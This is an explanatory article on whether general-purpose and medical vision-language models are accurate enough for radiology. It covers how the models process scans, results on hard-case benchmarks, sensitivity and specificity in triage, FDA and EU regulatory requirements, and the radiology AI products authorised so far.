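# General-purpose vision-language models in radiology: whether they are accurate enough for clinical use, and what specialised training must achieve

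## What vision-language models do with medical images

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, so anyone with an account can upload an X-ray and ask what it shows. Both patients and doctors do this. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot survey of ten radiologists and trainees in which use of consumer chatbots on difficult scans was widespread. Hospitals have been slower to adopt the models, and *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that they were not yet in wide use in healthcare.

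Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans (cross-sections of the body computed from X-rays) and MRI scans (which use magnetic fields instead). A vision-language model processes these images quite differently from a radiologist, and how it processes them partly determines whether it is accurate enough to help with diagnosis.

### One chest X-ray, from pixels to text

Suppose someone gives a chest X-ray to MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). MedGemma is a useful example because Google has published its design, which it shares with the general-purpose model Gemma 3. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how their models process images beyond how they divide them up and the size limits.

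Software first shrinks the X-ray to fit a square of 896 × 896 pixels, which removes more than four-fifths of the pixels in a 2,000 × 2,500 radiograph. It then cuts the square into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch. Because the encoder compares patches with one another, the vector also describes some of the patch's surroundings.

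To reduce computing costs, Gemma 3 cuts the number of image vectors before passing them to the language model. It averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 × 16 grid remains, 256 in all, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A linear projection (multiplication by a matrix of learned weights) then brings each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. That length is 2,560 numbers in the version of Gemma 3 that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined.

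The language model then handles the 256 vectors much as it handles text. It works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and the vectors serve as image tokens that join the tokens of the question in one sequence. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. "No pneumothorax" is therefore a likely continuation of a sequence that contains 256 image tokens, but this process doesn't guarantee that the image tokens had much influence on the answer. A later section explains how to check.

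The compression is severe. Each token covers a sixteenth of the image's width, which is a 2.5 cm square on an image 40 cm across. A small pneumothorax may show only as a hairline. That line isn't necessarily lost, because the token's vector can record that it crosses the square. But the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed input size can lead to "small objects disappearing". Google's remedy is to cut large images into crops and feed them in separately.

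It is not obvious how much this matters for radiology. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well even at 448 × 448 pixels. But most of the chest findings in its tests are large, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, so the result is only weak evidence that this resolution is enough for fine details such as a hairline fracture.

Newer general-purpose models keep far more of an image's detail. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 1,120 tokens per image. Recent Claude models use patches of 28 × 28 pixels and up to 4,784 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers. OpenAI documents up to 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, so the radiograph of 2,000 × 2,500 pixels would fit at full size, as 4,977 patches. But MedGemma 1.5, the newest version that Google lists, is still based on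 Gemma 3, which uses 256 tokens per image.

### What a single picture leaves out

Datta and colleagues gave each model 50 hard cases, with one picture per case and no clinical history or earlier scans. They instructed the models to give the single most specific diagnosis on one line, with no description or expression of doubt. This tests visual diagnosis in isolation, but it only partly resembles a radiologist's daily work.

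A CT study is a stack of slices, often several hundred, and the radiologist scrolls through all of them. MedGemma's encoder accepts only two-dimensional images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that feeds in up to 85 slices (21,760 tokens), one at a time, and selects 85 evenly spaced slices if a study has more. A chest CT of 340 slices would lose three out of every four. If the slices are 1 mm thick, anything thinner than 3 mm can fall entirely between two of the remaining slices. General-purpose models can take more images, up to 600 per request for some Claude models through the API, but the Claude chat application allows 20 per message, so a patient who pastes a CT into a chat window is nearly always sending only some of its slices.

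Brightness is a subtler loss. CT measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air about −1,000. An ordinary greyscale picture has only 256 shades. Radiologists get round this by changing the "window", the range of units that the screen spreads across its shades, and they switch between windows for lung, soft tissue, bone and brain as they read. Google's engineers imitated this by putting three windows into the red, green and blue channels of one colour image:

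| Channel | Range in Hounsfield units | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −1,024 to 1,024 | outlines of everything from lung to bone |
| Green | −135 to 215 | soft tissue and organs |
| Blue | 0 to 80 | brain tissue and fresh bleeding |

The arithmetic shows why they bothered. In the red channel each shade covers 8 units, so the whole range that matters for brain tissue gets ten shades. In the blue channel the same range gets all 256. A screenshot uploaded to a chatbot carries whichever window happened to be on the screen, and no amount of skill in the model can recover the rest. (MRI has no fixed scale of this kind. A study comes instead as several series of images, each of which makes different tissues bright.)

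Hospital scan files also have a header that records details such as the patient's age and the real size of a pixel. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models receive no metadata from an image, so unless a scale is printed on the picture, these models have no direct way to tell an 8 mm nodule from a 12 mm one.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe reporting as combining the images with the clinical history, comparing them with earlier examinations, and weighing possible diagnoses to answer the referring doctor's question. A lung shadow that has not changed in five years means something quite different from the same shadow in a patient whose last scan was clear. The full report also records what is normal.

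A model's score on a single-picture test may overstate or understate how well it would perform on whole studies. These tests withhold the patient's history and earlier scans, which would help. But they also make the task easier, because somebody has already found the slice that matters and the model doesn't have to search through hundreds. Datta and colleagues also kept only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that the picture itself could support, so the model never had to decide that nothing was wrong, which is a frequent and difficult decision.

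### Four kinds of system

People say "AI for radiology" of products that have little in common, and evidence about one kind often gets used to defend another.

General-purpose models are vision-language models that companies build for all subjects and sell to the public. GPT-6 Astra is a current example. OpenAI describes its model as "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans", and Anthropic states that Claude "is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs".

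A medical-domain model, such as MedGemma 1.5, is a general-purpose model trained further on broad medical data. Google tuned the first MedGemma's vision encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. Of these, 32.6 million were patches of microscope slides, and the remaining 635,000 or so covered X-rays, CT, MRI, skin photographs and eye images. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* presents the model as a starting point for developers, and the model's technical report warns against deploying it without clinical fine-tuning, which is further training on data from the intended task.

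Radiology-specific models learn mainly from scans and radiologists' reports. Harrison.Rad 1.5, from the company Harrison.ai, learned from about 6.5 million studies and covers X-rays and mammograms but not CT or MRI. Mall and colleagues state that it has no clearance for clinical use. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted the company's report-drafting software breakthrough device designation, according to the press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell.

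The oldest kind is the detector built for one finding, such as a program that checks every chest X-ray for pneumothorax and outputs a score. It can't discuss the case or draft a report, but a hospital can measure its accuracy at that one task. These detectors are still the standard to meet. The *MedGemma Technical Report* presents it as a success that MedGemma, after fine-tuning, performed comparably to specialised pneumothorax classifiers. Detectors are also changing. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, whose FDA clearance was reported in September (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data before its makers adapt it. It marks suspected abnormalities across the chest but still can't discuss them.

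### Measures of accuracy

Researchers tend to report different statistics for detectors and chatbots. Suppose a detector checks chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax. It flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 90%. It clears 810 of the 900 patients without a pneumothorax, so its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it clears, is also 90%. Neither number means much alone, because a program that flagged nobody would have a specificity of 100% and be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients while missing every pneumothorax.

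Most detectors output a score, and the hospital or the maker chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

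A chatbot's one-line answer usually has no such score behind it. Studies of general-purpose models therefore tend to report diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's single stated diagnosis is correct. Fifteen right out of 50 is 30%. (Datta and colleagues also gave half marks for partly correct answers, so their percentages run slightly higher than a strict count would.)

With only 50 cases, chance has a large effect on a model's score. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. GPT-5 scored 30%, with an interval of 20% to 42%, so its one-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show that it is more accurate. If a model got 150 of 500 cases right, it would also score 30%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 26% to 34%.

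The form of the question matters as much as the number of cases. Blind guessing scores almost nothing on open-ended questions, which require a free-text answer, but 25% on closed questions with four options. A model that could answer only a third of four-option questions, and picked at random on the rest, would still score 50%, so the same score on open-ended questions is a much stronger result.

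### Half right on hard cases

On the 50 open-ended cases of August 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that within about three months Gemini 3.0 Pro had passed the trainees, scoring somewhat over half. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the same laboratory's second test, which gave 200 cases to 16 models. The models' best raw accuracy was close to the human experts', but when points were deducted for confident mistakes, the experts led by 988.7 to 758 out of a possible 2,000.

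Whether a model that is right about half the time on hard cases is acceptable depends on the job. Some errors are acceptable in a suggestion that a radiologist checks but not in an unsupervised diagnosis. The cases were chosen to be hard, and Datta and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over to routine practice, so 50% here does not mean that half of ordinary patients would get a wrong answer. Hard cases still matter, though, because they are where a doctor is most tempted to ask for a second opinion.

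Early evidence conflicts on whether medical training can raise the figure. Of the systems Mall and colleagues tested, only Harrison.Rad 1.5 reached the pass mark on a simulated British radiology fellowship examination. But The Decoder reports that on the 200-case test, the models trained specifically for medical use tried to answer nearly everything and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

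## How accurate a model must be for each clinical role

The same score can mean different things depending on the question. How much a wrong answer matters depends on who looks at it before a doctor acts.

### What 50% means

If half the X-rays in a test show a fracture, random guessing would get about 50% right, so a model with that score is useless. On questions with four answer options, guessing would get about 25% right, so a score of 50% is twice as high as chance.

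Open-ended diagnosis is different because there are thousands of conditions to choose from. If a scan could show any of 1,000 equally likely conditions, and a model that is right half the time names one, the chance that the patient has it rises from 0.1% to 50%. That is very informative, but a doctor who treated every patient for the named condition would treat half of them for the wrong one.

The answer's value depends on how easily and safely the doctor can check it. A suggestion that is right half the time is well worth having if a blood test can confirm it or rule it out, but if that takes a brain biopsy, half the patients biopsied would not have the suspected disease. The figure of 1,000 also overstates the gain, because a radiologist has usually narrowed the list to a handful of diagnoses before asking for a second opinion.

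### Ten thousand chest X-rays

Most of a hospital's scans are straightforward, and many are normal. Accuracy is misleading for these scans too, but for a different reason. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 200 show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Accuracy is the share of all X-rays that a model classifies correctly. The last column describes a program that always answers "normal".

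| | Model A | Model B | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Pneumothoraces found | 100 | 190 | 0 |
| Pneumothoraces missed | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 980 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 90.1% | 98.0% |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for finding collapsed lungs. When 2% of patients are affected, accuracy equals 0.02 × sensitivity + 0.98 × specificity, so one point of specificity counts for as much as 49 points of sensitivity. Model A is more accurate than Model B because it raises fewer false alarms, and the program that raises none is the most accurate of the three.

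Now suppose the hospital uses the model for triage, which means sorting the worklist so that radiologists read the most urgent scans first. Assume all 10,000 X-rays are waiting, radiologists read the flagged ones first, and the order within each group is random. Without any software, the average patient with a pneumothorax is halfway down the queue. Model A moves that average to 28% of the way down, and Model B to 8%. Model B's 490 extra false alarms do little harm compared with this benefit, since each one only means that a radiologist reads a normal X-ray earlier than necessary.

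Model B's ten missed patients fall to an average of 56% of the way down the queue, so they wait longer than they would have with no software. The same happens to anyone with an urgent condition that the model doesn't look for.

Only 17% of Model A's alarms and 16% of Model B's indicate a real pneumothorax. Such alarms are reliable enough for deciding which image to read next, but far too unreliable to justify putting in a chest drain.

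Real triage products perform much like Model B. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, published by a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists test results for BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage product from the company Aidoc. Its sensitivity was 94.2% and its specificity 90.8%. In the test, 139 of the 619 X-rays (22%) showed a pneumothorax, so about three in four alarms were correct. Among the 10,000 patients above, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about one alarm in six correct. A hospital that looks only at the maker's test could underestimate how many alarms will be false, so it should redo the calculation with its own share of affected patients.

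### Who catches the mistake

Sorting the worklist is the least risky job because a radiologist still reads every scan. If the model fails to flag an abnormal scan, the main harm is that the patient waits longer. The software should therefore be judged by comparing waiting times with and without it, and whether it could outperform a radiologist hardly matters. However, if radiologists come to assume that unflagged scans are probably normal, they may read them less carefully and overlook abnormalities themselves. A trial of triage software should therefore measure both waiting times and what radiologists overlook on unflagged scans.

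Software that marks findings has more influence on the diagnosis, since the radiologist reads the scan with the marks on the screen. A false mark wastes time and may lead to an unnecessary CT, while a missing mark may cause the radiologist to stop looking. Only the radiologist can catch either error, so the radiologist and the software should be tested together. A reader study does this by having the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

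The gains in such studies are often modest. Innolitics, a consultancy that compiles the FDA's clearance summaries, describes an 18-reader study of the chest X-ray product qXR-Detect. The software raised the readers' AUC from 0.847 to 0.872 and cut their false positives from 0.42 to 0.33 per image, so it did not simply lead them to report more findings.

How much a detector helps depends heavily on who is using it. In a 240-case study of the chest X-ray product ChestView, also in Innolitics' records, the AUC for abnormalities of the pleural space (where a pneumothorax forms) rose by 0.127 among emergency physicians and by 0.034 among radiologists. An emergency department without a radiologist at night might reasonably buy software that a radiology department would find barely useful. A result from emergency physicians is therefore a poor guide to how much specialists would gain.

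A second reader is supposed to catch what the first reader missed. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and software can replace one of them. A cancer is then missed only if both the radiologist and the software miss it, so the software's sensitivity alone is a poor guide to how many cancers the pair will miss. Suppose the radiologist misses 20 cancers in 100. Software that catches 75% of cancers, and whose misses are unrelated to the radiologist's, would leave 5 of those 20 undetected. Software that catches 85%, but whose 15 misses all fall among the radiologist's 20, would leave 15. A fair test compares one radiologist plus the software with two radiologists, and it counts false alarms as well as missed cancers, because each false alarm may bring a healthy woman back for more tests.

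When a model drafts the report, the radiologist corrects and signs it. The draft can include a finding that isn't on the scan or omit one that is. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a radiologist who reads about an invented nodule knows where to check, but nothing in the text prompts a search for a nodule the model left out. The radiologist is the only safeguard, and after reading a fluent account of a normal chest, they no longer read the scan without expectations.

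An evaluation of draft reports should compare the reports radiologists sign with and without a draft, and count both the errors that drafts introduce and those they prevent. Harrison.ai's pilot study found that drafts cut reporting time by 49%, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, but time saved is not enough evidence because a radiologist who trusts a draft too readily will also finish quickly.

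Letting a model report normal scans alone removes the safeguard of a radiologist reading every scan. Model B would clear 8,830 of the 10,000 X-rays and be correct on about 99.9% of them, compared with about 98% for the program that always answers "normal". It would miss the same ten patients as it does when it only sorts the worklist, but no radiologist would find them later in the queue, and they would go home with a report that says their lungs are normal.

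A model that clears normal scans can send every doubtful one to a radiologist, so it doesn't have to be good at diagnosis in general. If it clears only 40% of scans but almost never clears a diseased patient, it still saves a great deal of work. The key measure is how many of the patients it clears have the disease. The model should be compared with the readers it replaces, on the same population and with follow-up long enough to find the cancers that appear between screening rounds.

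*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 breast examinations in Norway's national programme. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software rated high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. At a detection rate of 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly the rate in German screening, that comes to about 15 missed cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many other cancers the software would have caught that two radiologists missed, and on what the programme does with the time it saves.

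A patient who asks a chatbot about a scan is in the weakest position, because the patient can't check the answer and no radiologist sees it. False reassurance may lead someone to put off an appointment, and a false alarm may cause days of fear and a demand for needless tests. The chatbot may also have only a few slices of the study to go on.

When patients ask a chatbot to interpret their scans, its performance should be compared with what they would otherwise have done, which is usually to wait for the radiologist's report or call the doctor. The risk is greatest when the chatbot's answer replaces those steps. Asking a chatbot to explain a finished report is much safer, because a radiologist has already looked at the images and the model only has to put the text into plain words. The explanation can still be wrong, but the patient has the original report to take to a doctor.

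### What US regulators ask for

The FDA regulates AI that reads scans according to what the maker intends it to do, so no single standard covers all of it. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out four relevant types. All are in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and each has its own requirements, called "special controls".

| Regulation (21 CFR) | What the software does | What the maker must demonstrate |
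|---|---|---|
| 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Effective triage, for example a shorter time to review |
| 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Better performance by clinicians who use it |
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions as suspicious for cancer | Better performance by clinicians who use it |
| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings | Better performance by clinicians who use it |

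All four regulations also require tests of the software by itself. The tests must use suitable performance measures, a protocol that the maker fixes in advance, and enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases and scans from different equipment, to estimate performance in each. None of the regulations sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the readers in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The ChestView results show why this match matters.

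The limits on what each type of software may do matter as much as the tests. Triage software may not point to a location in the image or remove a scan from the queue. According to the FDA's classification page, it also may not give any information from its analysis beyond the alert. Software that marks findings may not recommend a diagnosis. A chatbot that describes whatever it finds, suggests a diagnosis and answers follow-up questions breaks several of these limits in one reply. Software that drafts reports doesn't fit neatly into these types either, since a full report also covers everything that is normal.

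The maker must also state on the label which patients and users the product is intended for, which scanners it works with, and in which situations it may fail. These requirements, routine for a pneumothorax detector, are much harder to meet for a model that accepts any image from anyone.

To sell a Class II device of these types, a company normally needs 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Numerical accuracy criteria apply at this stage. For EFAI PNXXR, a pneumothorax triage product tested on 800 X-rays, Innolitics reports that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The product's sensitivity was 97% (lower end 94%) and its specificity was 98% (lower end 96%). For another triage product, qXR-PTX-PE, Innolitics lists an AUC above 0.95 as the criterion.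 That product reached an AUC of 0.989 for pneumothorax, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 96.4%.

When a rule sets a minimum for the lower end of a confidence interval, a model's measured score must be above that minimum, and by a wider margin in a small test. A model would need to find about 88 of 100 pneumothoraces to pass, but finding 19 of 20 would not be enough. A product with a true sensitivity of 88% could pass and still miss about one pneumothorax in eight, so clearance does not show a hospital how accurate a product is. The products above did far better than their criteria required.

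As a rough standard, a general-purpose model used for pneumothorax triage should find about 95% of cases while clearing at least 90% of unaffected patients, because products already on sale do so. The model has to be tested on the same yes/no question as those products, with a similar mix of X-rays. Its score on hard open-ended cases, whether 50% or much higher, doesn't show whether it would pass this test.

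The evidence for software that marks findings comes from reader studies. Innolitics' *DeepTek CXR Analyzer v1.0* describes one that used 300 chest X-rays from 13 US hospitals. It measured readers' accuracy with the wAFROC, a score that rises when they mark an abnormality in the right place and falls when they make false marks. The score was 0.821 without the software and 0.893 with it. The software was trained on more than 100,000 images from 30 sites in India, so the study also tested whether its performance carried over to another country's patients and machines.

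In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt all four types from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions, and the FDA refused on April 1, 2026, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review). One of the company's arguments was that radiologists would readily notice if a product's performance changed, because they see the images too.

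Hospitals often say that a doctor will check the software's output. The FDA was replying to the same argument when it pointed out that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has misled someone, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A radiologist looking at a suspicious mark on a mammogram often can't tell whether it is a true or a false positive without a biopsy. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, made a related objection in its comment on the petition, saying that failures of radiology AI "may be silent". Unlike a broken scanner, a missed nodule is hard to notice because the result looks the same as one for a normal scan.

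The FDA also rejected the idea that a company's earlier clearance is evidence for its next product. According to Carey, the agency gave the example of one product code. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under that code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those companies had already won clearance for similar software, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's record when judging a new model. The FDA still clears many products, including at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

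The FDA recommended a predetermined change control plan for makers who want to update their software without a new application each time. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan in advance. This matters for products built on foundation models, which developers may want to retrain often. A hospital that uses a chatbot through its maker's ordinary service has no such protection, and the model may change after the hospital has tested it.

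### What European law asks for

In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis falls in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In these classes, the maker must satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Like the American rules, the regulation requires clinical evidence for the intended use but sets no general minimum for sensitivity.

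A CE mark can also be based on an older law. According to the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules, some existing devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the current regulation's much stricter requirements. A buyer should therefore ask which law a product's certificate falls under and exactly which use it covers.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties, such as human oversight, for AI in medical devices that need a notified body, which it treats as high-risk. These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for AI embedded in regulated products as 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection.

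That date may still change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's proposal would make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices. The proposal is still going through the legislature, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. For now, a hospital choosing software should look to the Medical Device Regulation, and a developer planning a product for 2028 has to prepare for both laws.

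### What regulators have authorised so far

Foundation models have begun to reach the market, but in narrow roles. In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities around the heart and the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the pleural space. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the clearance as one for "adjunctive" assessment, meaning that the software assists a clinician's own reading. Imaging Technology News reports that the software's underlying model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe.

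DeepHealth hopes to add functions to the product, but the clearance covers only marking those four categories. Even for a foundation model that can do many tasks, each new use needs its own evidence, or at least a change plan that the FDA has already accepted.

Report drafting is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough designation to First Read, which drafts report text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced a designation for its own drafting software in November. A designation is not permission to sell. In its announcement, Harrison.ai describes its software as investigational and reports that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the rest are recent and may still be authorised,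 so they should not all be counted as failures, but the low figure is a good reason not to treat a designation as an early clearance.

Europe has gone further in breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a Class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says it is the first breast AI in the world with such permission (VI Partners, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, 2026). Each remaining mammogram is still read by at least one radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who come in with a lump or other symptoms. That restriction makes sense because about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by Vara's estimate, and a woman with a lump is much more likely to have cancer.

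Vara monitors cancer detection, recall rates and changes in the mammography machines at each site. If these measures move outside set limits, the system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. This is sensible when a person doesn't check every scan, although it detects patterns of errors rather than individual missed cancers. Detection rates also take time to reveal a problem because cancers are rare in screening.

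The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* examines PRAIM, the study that Vara cites as the basis for the certificate. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's support, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists still read the mammograms, because the study tested the software as support for double reading. They also chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. PRAIM is strong evidence that radiologists can work well with Vara's software, but only indirect evidence about the mammograms that no radiologist will read.

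Vara can now sell this mode across the EU, but whether screening programmes can use it depends on national guidelines, some of which currently forbid it. None of the four US device types covers it, since each assumes that a clinician makes the decision. A maker would need another route, such as the one The Next Web describes for IDx-DR. The FDA authorised that software in 2018 to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a clinician's interpretation, so the agency does not object to all AI that works alone. IDx-DR, like Vara's software, looks for one disease in one kind of image.

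A clearance or certificate covers a use that the maker declares, and OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their general-purpose models are not for interpreting diagnostic scans such as CTs. A hospital that wanted to rely on ChatGPT or Claude to read an X-ray would have no clearance summary to consult and no label listing the patients, scanners and findings for which the model works, so it would have to produce that evidence itself. A product that gave patients readings of their own scans would also fit none of the four US device types, because they all assume that the user is a clinician.

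## What general-purpose models score on radiology cases

Hospitals have to rely on academic studies for evidence on how well ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini reads scans. Results in these studies range from 1% to 80% correct. Much of that spread comes from which cases the researchers chose, what they showed the model and how they asked the question, rather than from which model is better.

### Fifty hard cases

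GPT-5's score of 30% comes from the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE v1). Datta and colleagues collected difficult cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists picked 50 complex ones of a kind both had seen in the past five years. The set includes rare conditions such as Joubert syndrome, a malformation of the brain, but also more common ones such as acute appendicitis and a dislocated joint at the top of the shoulder.

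Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models diagnosed every case. The researchers ran each model three times in its ordinary web interface with its reasoning mode on, which makes the model work through a problem at length before it answers. Graders marked the answers without knowing whose they were, and gave half marks for partly correct ones. Every model scored below the trainees' 45% and far below the radiologists' 83%:

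| Model (August 2025) | All 50 cases | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| o3 | 23% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

Four of the five models did best on MRI, but that may only reflect which MRI cases were in the set. There were just 13, so the 95% interval around GPT-5's 45% runs from 25% to 67%. The radiologists also did best on them, at 98%. (The human figures by scan type need some caution. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 87% for the radiologists and 56% for the trainees, which doesn't match the overall 83% and 45%. The models' figures do match.)

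### Gemini 3.0 Pro against the trainees

In November 2025 the same laboratory gave the 50 cases to Google's next model. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports 51% from a single run in a web interface and an average of 57% from three runs through the developer API.

The claim in the title is true of these 50 cases, but they are weak evidence about hard cases in general. The 95% interval is about 38% to 64% around the 51% score and about 43% to 70% around the 57% score, so both intervals include the trainees' 45%. The trainees' figure is also an average of only four people, and another four might have done better or worse. The model's score also varied across its three API runs, in which it scored 29.5, 26 and 30 marks out of 50.

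The gap to the radiologists is much clearer, since their 83% is far above both intervals. Gemini 3.0 Pro's improvement over GPT-5 is also too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 scored 26% through the API with reasoning set to high, less than half of Gemini 3.0 Pro's API score.

A case of acute appendicitis shows some of what improved. GPT-5 couldn't reliably find the appendix, alternated between Crohn's disease and intussusception (one stretch of bowel sliding into the next), and wrongly chose intussusception. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it, ruled out several similar conditions and gave the right diagnosis. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3.0 Pro's raw accuracy came close to the experts' on the laboratory's later 200-case test, so its good result doesn't seem to depend on the original 50 cases.

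### A few pictures or the whole scan

RadLE v1 gives the model one picture and no patient history. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, August 2026) varied both. The study covers ten models and 720 cases, spread evenly over nine branches of radiology. Half the cases are English-language teaching cases from Eurorad, a public online collection, and half come from the daily work of a Chinese hospital. The newest models in the study are o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is better evidence about what raises or lowers a score than about how accurate current models are.

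Each model listed five diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Two radiologists graded every diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness. For a patient whose small bowel had swollen because of an inherited protein deficiency, "angioedema" earned 1 point, "hereditary angioedema" earned 2, and a diagnosis that also named the small bowel and the protein deficiency earned 3. The researchers multiplied each grade by a weight, from 1.0 for first place down to 0.2 for fifth, and kept the highest product. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scored 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, more than the 1.0 for a vague one in first place.

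Every model averaged below 1.5, half the maximum score. The table shows the four commercial models. "Key images" are those a radiologist selected as informative, and "whole scan" means every slice.

| | Teaching cases: history only | Teaching cases: history and key images | Hospital cases: history only | Hospital cases: history and key images | Hospital cases: history and whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
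| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Key images raised the scores of all ten models. All eight models that could process every slice scored 5% to 31% lower with the whole scan than with the key images, even though the whole scan includes everything in the key images. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell back to 0.54, the same score it had with no images.

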